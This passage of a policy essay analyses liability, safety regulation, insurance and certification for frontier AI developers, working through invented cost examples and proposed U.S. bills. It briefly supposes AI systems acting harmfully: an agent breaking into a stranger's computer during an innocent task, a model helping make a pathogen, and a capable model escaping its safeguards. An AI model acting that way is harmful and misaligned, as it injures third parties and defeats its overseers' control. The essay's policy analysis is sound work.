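In a second article from 1984, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell showed mathematically how rules and lawsuits can make up for each other's weaknesses. A regulator that can't tell which companies are more dangerous has to set one standard for all of them. The threat of lawsuits encourages the more dangerous companies to take more precautions, but it is too weak on its own because some companies can't pay damages and others are never sued.

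In a hypothetical example, two developers are about to release models, and the regulator doesn't know that Model B is much more dangerous than Model A. Testing a model and fixing the problems found costs $2 million if done at a basic level and $8 million if done thoroughly.

| Expected harm | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | $5 million | $35 million |
| Basic tests | $2 million | $25 million |
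| Thorough tests | $1 million | $5 million |

Suppose liability is strict, but victims manage to sue over only half of the harm. If both developers obey whatever rules exist and otherwise choose the cheapest option, these are the results:

| Policy | Model A | Model B | Testing costs plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only | No tests | Thorough | $18 million |
| Basic tests required, no lawsuits | Basic | Basic | $31 million |
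| Thorough tests required, no lawsuits | Thorough | Thorough | $22 million |
| Basic tests required, plus lawsuits | Basic | Thorough | $17 million |
| Immunity in return for basic tests | Basic | Basic | $31 million |

With lawsuits only, Model A's developer skips the tests because they would cost $2 million and save only $1.5 million in damages. The basic rule gets Model A tested, and the threat of lawsuits still gives Model B's developer a reason to test thoroughly. Immunity also gets Model A tested, but it leaves Model B's developer with no reason to do more than the minimum. The total is the same as if the state had required basic tests and abolished lawsuits.

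The exchange looks better when lawsuits are weak. If victims could sue over only a tenth of the harm, neither developer would test voluntarily, and the total under lawsuits alone would be $40 million. Immunity for basic tests would persuade Model B's developer to run them, lowering the total to $32 million. Requiring the basic tests and keeping the lawsuits would still do slightly better, at $31 million.

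Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson found another reason to combine safety rules with liability in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). In their model, companies don't know how much care a court will demand, so some take too little and others too much. A safety rule can correct part of the error. AI developers face the same uncertainty, since courts have hardly begun to decide what reasonable care means for them. Van der Merwe and colleagues likewise expect safety rules to give juries a baseline for judging a highly technical question. They note that aviation, nuclear power, driving and food production are all subject to both rules and liability.

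### Breaking a rule and following one

Courts already use safety rules to help decide lawsuits. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, many courts treat an unexcused violation of a safety law as proof of carelessness if the violation caused the type of accident the law was meant to prevent and hurt someone it was meant to protect. California courts instead presume carelessness and let the defendant rebut the presumption.

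Suppose a large developer promises in its SB 53 framework to test whether its models can help people make pathogens, then skips the test, and one of its models helps somebody kill 300 people. The victims' families could try to use the violation as proof of negligence. They would still need to show that the test would have made a difference, and a judge might hesitate to apply the doctrine to a standard the developer wrote for itself. The owner of the machines ruined by the worm would have a weaker argument, since SB 53 probably doesn't cover that kind of misuse.

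Breaking a safety rule hurts a developer in court more than following it helps. A driver who stays under the speed limit in thick fog may still be driving too fast. Legislators set the limit for ordinary conditions and can't foresee every situation, so courts treat compliance as evidence of care but also consider the other facts. An AI developer that passed every required test but ignored its engineer's warning may also be found negligent.

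Conditional liability protection changes this by making compliance a reason to end or weaken a lawsuit. It treats rules and liability as substitutes, so a developer that accepts more of one gets less of the other.

Shavell argued in 1984 that following regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. If it did, no company would do more than the rules required, although some should because they are unusually dangerous or can take extra precautions cheaply. Van der Merwe and colleagues make a similar point about AI. They accept that conditional protection might be one way to balance innovation with safety, but warn that it could freeze safety practices while the field is still learning what works.

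Ramakrishnan suggests instead raising liability for developers that skip outside audits. A developer that lost a lawsuit would owe damages beyond ordinary compensation if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors might have to pay personally. Like the exchange, this would encourage companies to hire auditors without requiring it, but injured people would keep their claims. It would also give developers much less reason to support the bill.

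### Proposals to expand liability

Several bills would go further and make developers easier to sue. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make the broadest change for catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, wrote it as a model bill for state legislators. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm by treating their work as an ultra-hazardous activity, much as courts treat blasting. According to the institute's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own. A 2025 California law already bars that defense. The model bill is almost the reverse of SB 3444, which would protect careless developers in the largest disasters.

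Rhode Island's 2025 bills S 0358 and H 5224 would make developers liable for harm to people who weren't using the AI system. According to the Rhode Island General Assembly, a developer would not be liable if the user caused the harm intentionally or negligently, or if the system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same task. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes this as similar to strict liability.

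The Rhode Island bill would not help a family suing over a user's suicide. It also would not help the worm's victims, since a criminal user caused the damage. But if an AI agent broke into a stranger's computer while working on an innocent task, the computer's owner would not need to identify the developer's mistake, because a careful human wouldn't have broken in. Ball's framework separates misuse from other harms in nearly the same way. It would reduce liability for misuse, while the Rhode Island bill would increase liability for some other harms, so a legislature could in principle adopt both.

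New York's Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act would make developers strictly liable for injuries to non-users. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, the act would apply only to models that cost over $100 million and exceed a computing threshold. The bill was in committee in January 2026.

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, considers it premature to rely on tort law while norms for AI are still forming. He also argues that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers, an argument Weil (2025) responds to in *The Case for AI Liability*. The New York bill and the institute's model bill largely avoid hurting smaller developers by covering only frontier models. They do nothing about differences between states' rules, which only Congress can remove.

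The Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal right to sue both AI developers and the businesses that deploy their systems. Ramakrishnan describes it as based on product liability. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking by those agents, according to Nextgov's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

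Representative Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026 (Targeted News Service, *Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable*, 2026). Wu describes the bill as an attempt to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm, which would make it easier for third parties to sue. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

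Trahan also wrote the revised FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed both of her bills, developers would face outside checks and a greater risk of lawsuits, as they would under the SAFE AI Act.

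## Harms larger than a developer can pay for

The threat of a lawsuit deters a company less once the damages would exceed what it can pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, even if it can pay part of what it owes.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains how being unable to pay for a harm changes behavior before any accident. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats the accident as a $30,000 loss. He may therefore take too little care, and may also take up an activity he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars in damage, only because it could never pay that much. An AI developer faces similar choices when it decides how much to spend on making a model safe and whether to release it.

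### A developer with $50 billion

Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of a harm of size H by d. Society gains d × H on average, so the precaution is worth taking if c is less than d × H. A developer with assets W cannot pay more than W, so it gains only d times the smaller of H and W.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has $50 billion and faces two risks. One is a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which a $200 million precaution would cut to 0.1 percent. The other is a 2 percent chance of a $5 billion accident, which a $30 million precaution would cut to 1 percent. Assume for now that the developer is strictly liable and that victims always sue.

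| | $1 trillion catastrophe | $5 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $200 million | $30 million |
| Gain to society | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Gain to the developer, ordinary liability | $50 million | $50 million |
| Gain to the developer, shield for harms above $1 billion | $0 | $0 |

Under ordinary liability, the developer takes the precaution against the accident because it would have to pay the whole $5 billion. It does not take the precaution against the catastrophe, even though society would gain five times what that precaution costs.

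Adding a shield for all harms above $1 billion, the threshold for property damage in Illinois SB 3444, would leave the developer with nothing to gain from either precaution, so it would stop guarding against the accident too. A shield that only capped damages at $1 billion would be nearly as bad. The developer would gain $1 million from the precaution against the catastrophe and $10 million from the precaution against the accident, and would take neither.

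A threshold can even leave a developer worse off for limiting the damage. If an emergency shutdown system would reduce the loss from $5 billion to $900 million, a shielded developer that installed it would owe $900 million instead of nothing.

### What the shield gives up and what it can buy

Shielding the developer from liability for the catastrophe does society very little harm. Liability was giving the developer only 5 percent of the incentive it should have had, and the developer was refusing the precaution anyway. Probably the best argument for shielding developers from the largest disasters is that the lawsuits victims could no longer bring were not preventing much. For the accident, however, the shield removes an incentive that was working perfectly.

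But a developer won't pay much for protection from lawsuits that could recover only a small part of the damages. The catastrophe would cost this developer $50 billion and has a 0.2 percent chance of happening, so full protection is worth $100 million to it. If a legislature offers the shield only to developers that take the $200 million precaution, this one will decline.

The offer would change the developer's decision only for a precaution that costs between $50 million and $100 million. The developer would take a cheaper precaution without the shield and refuse a more expensive one even with it. Within that range, the exchange is good for society, which gives up a weak deterrent and gets a $1 billion reduction in expected harm.

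For the accident, the range is the same, but the exchange is a bad deal. Ordinary liability already gives the developer reason to take any precaution that costs less than $50 million, the precaution's full value to society. The exchange would either reward the developer for a precaution it would have taken anyway or lead it to spend more than the precaution is worth. This result depends on victims always suing. If they rarely do, the exchange can be useful for smaller harms too.

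Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. A strictly liable developer that takes a precaution still pays if the harm happens, while under negligence a developer that a court considers careful pays nothing. Taking the precaution against the catastrophe therefore saves the developer $100 million under negligence, compared with $50 million under strict liability. That is still too little to justify the $200 million precaution, but it would justify one that cost $80 million.

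The exchange offers developers this saving. They can't be sure which precautions a court would accept as reasonable, so the main benefit to them is certainty. If they could be sure, they would gain nothing from a shield that required the same precautions.

### Developers worth more than a trillion dollars

Fifty billion dollars is far too low for the most valuable developers today. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). It ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). OpenAI was reportedly raising money that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

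A developer can't pay victims with its market value, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at about $131 billion in October, before the share sale, and its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. A developer could raise more by selling shares or borrowing, but investors would pay much less for a company that had just caused a catastrophe. If it went bankrupt, its victims might have to share what was left with its other creditors.

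The next table repeats the calculation for three values of W: the original $50 billion, Anthropic's money on hand, and its value at the offering. It also adds a harm of $16 trillion, which Friedman (2025) cites in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* as an estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States. The reductions in risk are still invented.

| Harm | Reduction in its chance | Gain to society | Developer's gain, W = $50 billion | W = $131 billion | W = $1.5 trillion |
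|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1 percentage point | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.1 percentage points | $1 billion | $50 million | $131 million | $1 billion |
| $16 trillion | 0.01 percentage points | $1.6 billion | $5 million | $13 million | $150 million |

Liability would be enough to make Anthropic spend $200 million on preventing a trillion-dollar catastrophe if its owners really stood to lose $1.5 trillion, but not if they stood to lose only the money the company has on hand. Either way, the damage from a new pandemic would far exceed what the company could pay.

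The comparison matters more at the low end. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion in damage, and Anthropic could have paid for it with the money it had in October. The pathogen in the earlier example killed 300 people, a loss of about $3 billion at the roughly $10 million per life that U.S. regulators use. Juries usually award somewhat less. Anthropic could pay $3 billion more than forty times over. It has also agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

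The argument that a shield gives up little deterrence does not support a threshold as low as $1 billion, at least for the richest developers. Lawsuits could strongly deter them from causing harms of $1 billion to $100 billion, and a shield would remove that deterrent. A threshold in the trillions would fit the argument much better, but few developers would do much testing to get a shield that covered only harms that large.

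The argument fits smaller developers better. SB 3444 would have covered any company that spent more than $100 million on computing for a model, and a startup that spent that much might have only $1 billion or $2 billion to lose. Rich developers can also limit how much they could lose, since companies can sometimes shield their assets from liability, as Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. A developer might release its riskiest models through a subsidiary that owned very little, and victims would then have to persuade a court to make the parent company pay.

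A high valuation also gives a developer reasons for caution apart from lawsuits. Suppose customers and investors fled after a catastrophe and Anthropic's value fell by $1 trillion before anyone had sued. Reducing the chance of that by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $1 billion to its owners even if the company had complete immunity. But the owners also have more to lose from falling behind. If testing delayed a release by a month, and the delay reduced the company's value by 1 percent, the test would cost them $15 billion. Most of that value might go to a competitor, in which case society would lose much less than the developer. Friedman thinks this race is one of the main reasons developers spend too little on safety.

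Insurance does not change these figures much. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP), Weil said that, as he understood it, policies top out at around $10 billion, which would pay for 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. Anthropic warned investors in its October filing that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also said that its current insurance might not be sufficient, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Weil's figure suggests that the warning is more than a formality, although a company selling shares has legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong.

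### When nobody can sue

Some harms would go uncompensated even if the developer had unlimited money, because no one could bring a lawsuit. This would happen if an AI system killed everyone or did enough damage to stop the courts from working. Weil groups these cases with harms too large to insure and calls them all "practically non-compensable".

The calculation should multiply the developer's gain by the chance that a lawsuit follows the harm. That chance is zero for extinction, so liability gives the developer no reason to prevent it. The people who run the company would die too, and presumably want to avoid that. But Weil points out that they don't feel the loss of eight billion people as strongly as they would if they had to bear all of it.

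The chance of a lawsuit is also low for some much smaller harms, such as a stolen bank login that nobody traces to AI. Because lawsuits are unlikely in all of these cases, granting a shield gives up little, but the shield is also worth almost nothing to the developer, since no company will pay for tests to get protection from a lawsuit it doesn't expect.

### Extra damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system did modest harm but might easily have done far more, its developer would compensate the actual victims and also pay a new kind of punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked. Part of the punitive damages could go to a fund for AI safety.

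In the interview, he imagines a system that could have caused either of two disasters. The odds that it would kill a million people were 1 in 10,000, and the odds that it would wipe out humanity were one in a million. The expected toll is 100 deaths from the smaller disaster and about 8,000 from extinction, counting only people now alive. At $10 million a life, the developer had imposed $81 billion of expected harm on everyone else. Courts would spread this sum over the smaller accidents for which victims could sue, assigning more of it to those where the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

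Courts would also need to decide which harms are too large to insure. Weil used a threshold of $1 trillion in his paper, but he would start lower and let developers raise it. If a company showed that it could buy a $100 billion policy, the court would leave harms below $100 billion to ordinary damages.

The plan works only if near misses are likely enough to keep the punitive award within what the developer can pay. In the invented example, the catastrophe has an expected cost of $2 billion, and the developer already expects to pay $100 million of that in ordinary damages, so punitive damages have to supply the other $1.9 billion. If there is a 10 percent chance that releasing the model leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit, the award has to be $19 billion, which the developer can pay. If the chance is only 2 percent, the award has to be $95 billion, which the developer cannot pay,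 so it is judgment-proof again.

The probabilities are also unknown. If a jury thought the chance of extinction was one in ten million instead of one in a million, the $81 billion would shrink to $9 billion, and no expert could tell the jury which probability was right. Weil replies that juries don't have to be accurate, as long as they aren't systematically biased. Juries can also learn something from how a system failed about the risk its developer should have seen.

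His reply would work if the developer could pay any award. Suppose the right award is $40 billion, but half of juries award nothing and the other half award $80 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $50 billion would pay nothing half the time and $50 billion the other half, an average of only $25 billion. Because the developer can't pay more than it owns, the overestimates don't fully offset the underestimates, and unbiased juries would still deter too little.

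Current law would not allow these awards either. Courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the Constitution limits the size of punitive damages relative to compensatory damages. A $19 billion award for an accident that did $10 million in damage would be 1,900 times the harm.

A legislature could combine Weil's damages with a shield for very large harms, because near misses usually cause too little harm to reach the shield's threshold. The statute would have to state explicitly that juries may count the risk of a disaster for which the developer would have been immune. The original version of SB 813 would have ruled out this combination for certified models, since its defense covered injuries of every size.

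### Making competitors pay

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania when he published his proposal, called for shared residual liability. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the harm, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. He modeled the plan on state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies help pay the claims of a competitor that fails.

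Suppose there are five developers with $50 billion each. Together they could pay $250 billion toward the $1 trillion catastrophe, so the $200 million precaution would save them $250 million on average. The developer that has to take the precaution would save only $50 million of that. The other four would save $200 million between them, so they could offer to pay most of the cost, or threaten to stop cooperating with the developer if it refuses.

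Friedman expects this kind of bargaining to lead to safety agreements, shared audits and free exchange of tools for making models safer. He suggests an antitrust exemption to ensure such agreements are legal. The companies might also insure one another, as many of the largest U.S. law firms do, and charge more to members that take more risks.

A developer might be less careful if its competitors pay for part of the damage it causes. Friedman's simplest solution is to make competitors pay only after the developer has spent everything it has, so its owners would lose as much as they do now. He considers exceptions for cases where letting the developer fail would be dangerous, for instance because a foreign competitor might buy what was left of it. In those cases, the developer could repay the companies that paid over time.

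The weakest part of the plan is how it divides the cost among companies. Friedman wants riskier companies to pay more, but suggests estimating risk from computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly measure how big a company is. If a developer doubled its spending on safety, its share would stay the same, and if it earned more because customers trusted it, its share would go up. A regulator could base the shares on test results instead, but it would need reliable tests, and much of the plan's appeal is that it doesn't depend on regulators knowing how to make models safe.

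Competitors may not be able to judge one another's safety either. METR read an internal version of Anthropic's risk report and still wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. As a competitor, OpenAI would presumably be shown less than METR was. If developers can't judge one another's safety, they would be liable for a danger they could neither measure nor control.

Shared liability is also incompatible with a shield. Friedman acknowledges that his plan works only if courts hold the original developer liable. If a statute makes that developer immune, it owes no damages, so the other companies have no shortfall to cover. Even without a shield, the industry would struggle to pay for the worst harms. Anthropic and OpenAI together are worth about $2.75 trillion at the lower of Anthropic's two valuations, which is about a sixth of the estimated cost of COVID-19.

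### Compulsory insurance

A developer that might go bankrupt has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. If a person with $30,000 in assets insured himself for $100,000 of harm, 70 percent of his premium would cover damages he could never have paid himself. A legislature could require him to buy the policy before he did anything dangerous.

Shavell's 2005 paper shows how requiring liability insurance can make people more careful. Someone with $100,000 in assets and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay $1,000. Reducing the chance to 0.9 percent saves him $100. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of coverage, his premium is $5,000, and the same reduction in risk lowers it by $500. His financial incentive to be careful is five times as large, and he gets the saving before anyone is hurt.

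If insurers could cover the whole $1 trillion catastrophe, the hypothetical developer would pay a premium of about $2 billion. The $200 million precaution would halve the premium, so the developer would take it. The developer might instead decide not to release the model if it was not worth the premium.

But this depends on the insurer knowing whether the developer took the precaution. If the insurer can't tell, it charges the same premium either way, and a fully insured developer saves nothing by being careful. Before the requirement, being careful would have saved it $50 million. In Shavell's model, full insurance leads people to take no care at all when insurers can't observe it. Even partial insurance makes them less careful in that case, partly because someone who has paid a large premium has less left to lose.

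An insurer can check fairly easily whether a developer has installed particular safeguards or hired a monitoring team. It is harder to judge whether these measures would stop a much more capable model from escaping, and the evidence in METR's review suggests that insurers could not do so yet. Better tests would help them, so compulsory insurance might need a testing mandate to work.

If insurance policies top out at around $10 billion, a law requiring $1 trillion of coverage would stop every developer from releasing a model unless it could show that it had the money itself. Developers could meet a $10 billion requirement, but it would do little about the catastrophe. The developer and its insurer together could pay $60 billion instead of $50 billion. Even if the insurer noticed every precaution, the developer's gain from taking precautions would rise from $50 million to at most $60 million.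 For a startup with $1 billion, the same requirement could multiply the incentive to take precautions by more than ten.

Shavell also considers requiring a minimum level of assets. This would keep out companies that had almost nothing to lose, and unlike insurance it wouldn't make anyone careless. It would also keep out some companies that could easily pay for the harm they could be expected to cause on average, but not for the worst case. In AI, it would leave the market to a few very rich developers.

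### Why a fine can be smaller than the harm

All three of these repairs are meant to make the developer's expected payment as large as the expected harm. A mandate does not need to do this, because its penalty applies whenever a regulator finds that a developer skipped a required precaution, whether or not there was a catastrophe. The penalty only has to make skipping the precaution more expensive than taking it.

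The precaution against the hypothetical catastrophe costs $200 million and saves the developer $50 million in expected damages. An expected fine of just over $150 million is therefore enough to change its decision. If the regulator catches half of violations, the fine itself has to be a little over $300 million. For lawsuits alone to have the same effect, the developer would need at least $200 billion to lose, four times what it has. A fine works better because a developer that skips the precaution has a 50 percent chance of being fined, but its chance of being sued rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

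The fine also works for harms that leave nobody to sue, because the state collects it before the harm occurs, but it has to be large enough. California's SB 53 has a maximum of $1 million per violation, so a developer could still save a great deal of money by skipping this precaution. The European Union's limit of 3 percent of annual revenue would be adequate here for a company as large as Anthropic. Mowshowitz gives its revenue as $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and 3 percent of that quarter alone is about $500 million. But a small developer may be as unable to pay a $300 million fine as a $300 million judgment. Regulators can stop such a developer from releasing its model. Shavell also suggests criminal penalties, since the threat of prison works on people who have no money to lose.

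A mandate also has to require developers to fix what the tests find. Suppose that testing the model costs $20 million and fixing the problems costs the other $180 million. A law that requires only tests and disclosure would get the developer to spend the $20 million. The developer would still gain only $50 million from the $180 million fix, so it may publish the bad results and release the model anyway. It might then lose some customers, or the published results might help victims prove recklessness. But if the threat of a $50 billion judgment didn't persuade the developer to make the fix, making that judgment more likely may not either.

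Legislators who want to keep lawsuits alongside a mandate should say so in the law. Weil recommends a savings clause, which states that the rules leave people's right to sue intact. He warns that judges sometimes decide that safety rules displace tort claims, even when the legislature never said so. A mandate could then accidentally shield developers from lawsuits, with no negotiation over what they should do in return.

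Shavell also points out that safety rules make a company take precautions but don't make it pay for the danger that remains. After the $200 million precaution, there is still a 0.1 percent chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe. That is an expected harm of $1 billion, of which the developer expects to pay only $50 million. If the model's total benefit is $600 million and the developer collects all of it, the developer will take the precaution, release the model and make a profit. Society would be better off without the model, but no fine for skipping tests would keep it off the market, because the developer would have run the tests.

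## The case for the exchange, premise by premise

A supporter of the exchange can accept most of these complaints about lawsuits, since doubts about lawsuits are where the argument starts. It has five premises:

1. Lawsuits are a poor way to govern user misuse of a general-purpose technology.
2. Private certifiers can adapt to new models faster than agencies or statutes can.
3. Protection from lawsuits is valuable enough that developers will volunteer for certification.
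4. Competition among certifiers will not lower their standards.
5. Legislatures will pass an exchange where they would not pass a mandate.

### Misuse and the telephone company

Ball expects AI to become a technology that most other activity depends on, like telephone service or electricity. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. An electricity company may have to pay when a badly maintained power line starts a fire, but not when a customer uses its electricity to commit a crime. Ball thinks that making AI developers pay for misuse would eventually make them pay for the harms of civilization itself. As a warning, he cites SB 222, a 2025 California bill by Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047. It would have let people sue fossil fuel companies over the Los Angeles wildfires, on the theory that burning fuel had caused the fires by changing the climate.

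Courts normally limit such claims by asking whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Ball doubts that this would work for AI, because people use intelligence for everything they do. He imagines a world in which humans think like apes. Someone then finds a spring whose water gives drinkers full human intelligence, and fences off the spring to sell the water. If the seller were liable for everything people later did with their intelligence, nobody would stay in that business for long.

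But a phone company doesn't create the calls it carries, and it generally can't refuse the fraudulent ones because it doesn't listen to them. A developer trains its model, decides which requests the model should refuse, and can test before release whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. The owner of the spring can't sell water that helps surgeons but not poisoners, whereas developers try to do something like that with every model. Negligence law also doesn't make a company pay for every harm it could foresee, so in the worm case, a developer that had tested carefully and installed reasonable safeguards would owe nothing.

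The comparison may even support a mandate. Ball notes that many industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, and that lawmakers protect them because statutes and regulation handle their harms better than lawsuits do. An electricity company can't opt out of safety regulation by agreeing to face more lawsuits. If AI is like electricity, the natural policy is compulsory regulation with some legal protection.

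Ball's complaints about the courts themselves don't depend on the comparison. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first standards of care, based on the facts of whichever cases came first. Similar injuries can bring very different awards. He worries that in a race with China, a single bad ruling could set American developers back by much more than a month. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, whatever its share of the blame. Liability has grown excessive before, and by the 1980s vaccine makers, airplane manufacturers, day care providers and even local governments were struggling to buy insurance.

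These problems are real, but the exchange would remove only some of them. Under Ball's framework, victims of misuse could still sue by alleging gross negligence. A jury with no expertise would then have to decide whether a developer had been grossly careless or merely careless, which is probably no easier than deciding whether it had been careless at all.

He also cites estimates that only about half the money paid in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85 percent under the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. That program exists to pay people injured by vaccines, but Ball's safe harbor includes no compensation program, so someone injured through misuse of a certified developer's model would usually get nothing from the developer. The figures better support the compensation funds that Haykel calls the "net".

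#### Open-weight models

Lawsuits could be especially hard on developers that publish their models' weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer usually can't monitor their use. Users can also often remove the safeguards cheaply. Ball argues that any kind of liability would become strict liability in practice for these developers, because a plaintiff could always point to a safeguard that a closed model has and an open one lacks.

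He is right about the technical gap, but a court can consider the benefits of openness when it decides what was reasonable. If a model is dangerous enough, publishing its weights may be careless, as Ramakrishnan argues about releasing models in general. A certifier would face the same difficulty as a jury, because it would have to hold open models to a standard they can't meet or certify them under a weaker one. Ball suggests separate standards for them. In 2025 he thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change with the next generation. A specialist body would probably be better than a jury at noticing when it changes, but the specialists could just as well work for the government.

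The premise is most convincing for everyday misuse, such as theft by someone who learned programming from a chatbot. It is much less convincing for pathogens and cyberattacks, which developers already know to test for and which led legislators to want tests.

### Are private certifiers faster?

Senator McNerney promised that the experts certifying models under SB 813 could "nimbly adapt to evolving technology". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) also quotes a group of academics and civil society experts who supported the bill because they thought traditional agencies would struggle to regulate such an unpredictable technology.

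Ball gives more specific reasons to prefer private certifiers to a government regulator. Agencies adopt new technology late, he says, while he expects certifiers to use AI to write tests and monitor developers. He says Congress also underfunds agencies that both parties support, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips with too little money and outdated computer systems. Philanthropists, by contrast, are eager to pay for private AI governance. Developers might also share more with a neutral private body than with a regulator that could use the information against them. Ball also fears that doctors, lawyers, universities and other groups threatened by AI would lobby a central regulator to hold AI back, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work.

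He acknowledges that governments can hire good people. By most accounts, he says, the British and American AI safety institutes had hired well.

METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in the month after the attack, which is decent evidence that private evaluators can move quickly. But METR did this without a state license or the power to protect anyone from lawsuits. A legislature can also use private inspectors under a mandate, as Illinois did in SB 315. The premise's main weakness in the case for the exchange is that even if private certifiers are much faster than agencies, it doesn't follow that developers should get legal protection for hiring them.

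Licensing could also slow certifiers down. Under the March text of SB 813, the Attorney General could revoke a certifier's designation if the certifier systematically failed to follow its approved plan, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. A certifier with an outdated plan would have had to follow it and risk revocation for obsolete methods, depart from it and risk revocation for noncompliance, or request approval of a new plan and wait.

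Courts may demand even more government supervision. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, a cautiously favorable commentary, compares the bill's certifiers to FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA grew out of voluntary associations, and the federal government gradually gave it formal powers to make and enforce rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel a brokerage without adequate government oversight. If AI certifiers acquired similar powers, a government office might have to review their most important decisions, and those decisions could then take effect only as fast as the office reviewed them.

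The exchange handles this problem better than a mandate would. A brokerage that FINRA expels may have to close, but a developer that loses a voluntary certificate only goes back to facing ordinary lawsuits. Courts have less reason to worry about a private body whose power is so limited.

### Would developers volunteer?

The first version of SB 813 offered near-total immunity to anyone who developed or used a certified model, and it required nothing of companies that didn't seek certification. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, which all lobby for business, still opposed it.

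The California Chamber of Commerce thought the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to approve certifiers. It asked what terms such as "significant harm" and "heightened care" meant, and what objective test could replace "acceptable mitigation of risk". It also objected to excluding industry from the certifiers. TechNet made a similar objection and feared that "overly academic" certifiers would give too much weight to public disclosures and too little to a company's internal testing. It wanted California to rely on established standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, as the state's air pollution and motor vehicle agencies had done. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists Chamber of Progress as an opponent without giving its reasons.

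The committee quotes objections from two groups. Both mainly wanted to know who would write the standards and what they would say, and neither objection was that the protection was too weak. Their concern about the standards is odd if any company could ignore them. Most likely, they didn't expect the standards to stay voluntary for long. Courts treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, so a developer without a certificate would begin to look careless once its competitors had one. Customers might insist on certification, and a later legislature might require it. Reason Foundation likewise warned lawmakers not to create expectations too early about what regulations should exist. If this is right, developers might well join, but their reason would be that staying out had become risky.

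Supporters could reply that these groups speak for many companies that will never train a frontier model. No frontier developer was on record for or against the bill in April 2025. Since then, however, Anthropic has opposed SB 3444, OpenAI has disowned that bill's safe harbor, and both supported SB 813 once its legal protection was removed.

Developers have also agreed to outside checks without liability protection. On December 3, 2026, the chairs of the White House's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of their nonbinding accord, including the auditor pledges, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Perhaps developers will accept audits to earn goodwill or avoid stricter rules. A company can break a nonbinding promise with few consequences, so a legislature might still want to offer protection in return for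 a firmer commitment. But a developer could also leave the exchange whenever it decided that the protection was no longer worth the trouble.

Ball's safe harbor may not be worth much to developers today. Many of the current lawsuits allege that chatbots harmed their users, and the safe harbor probably wouldn't cover those. It would matter mainly for catastrophes that haven't happened, and a developer's losses in those are already limited to what it can pay.

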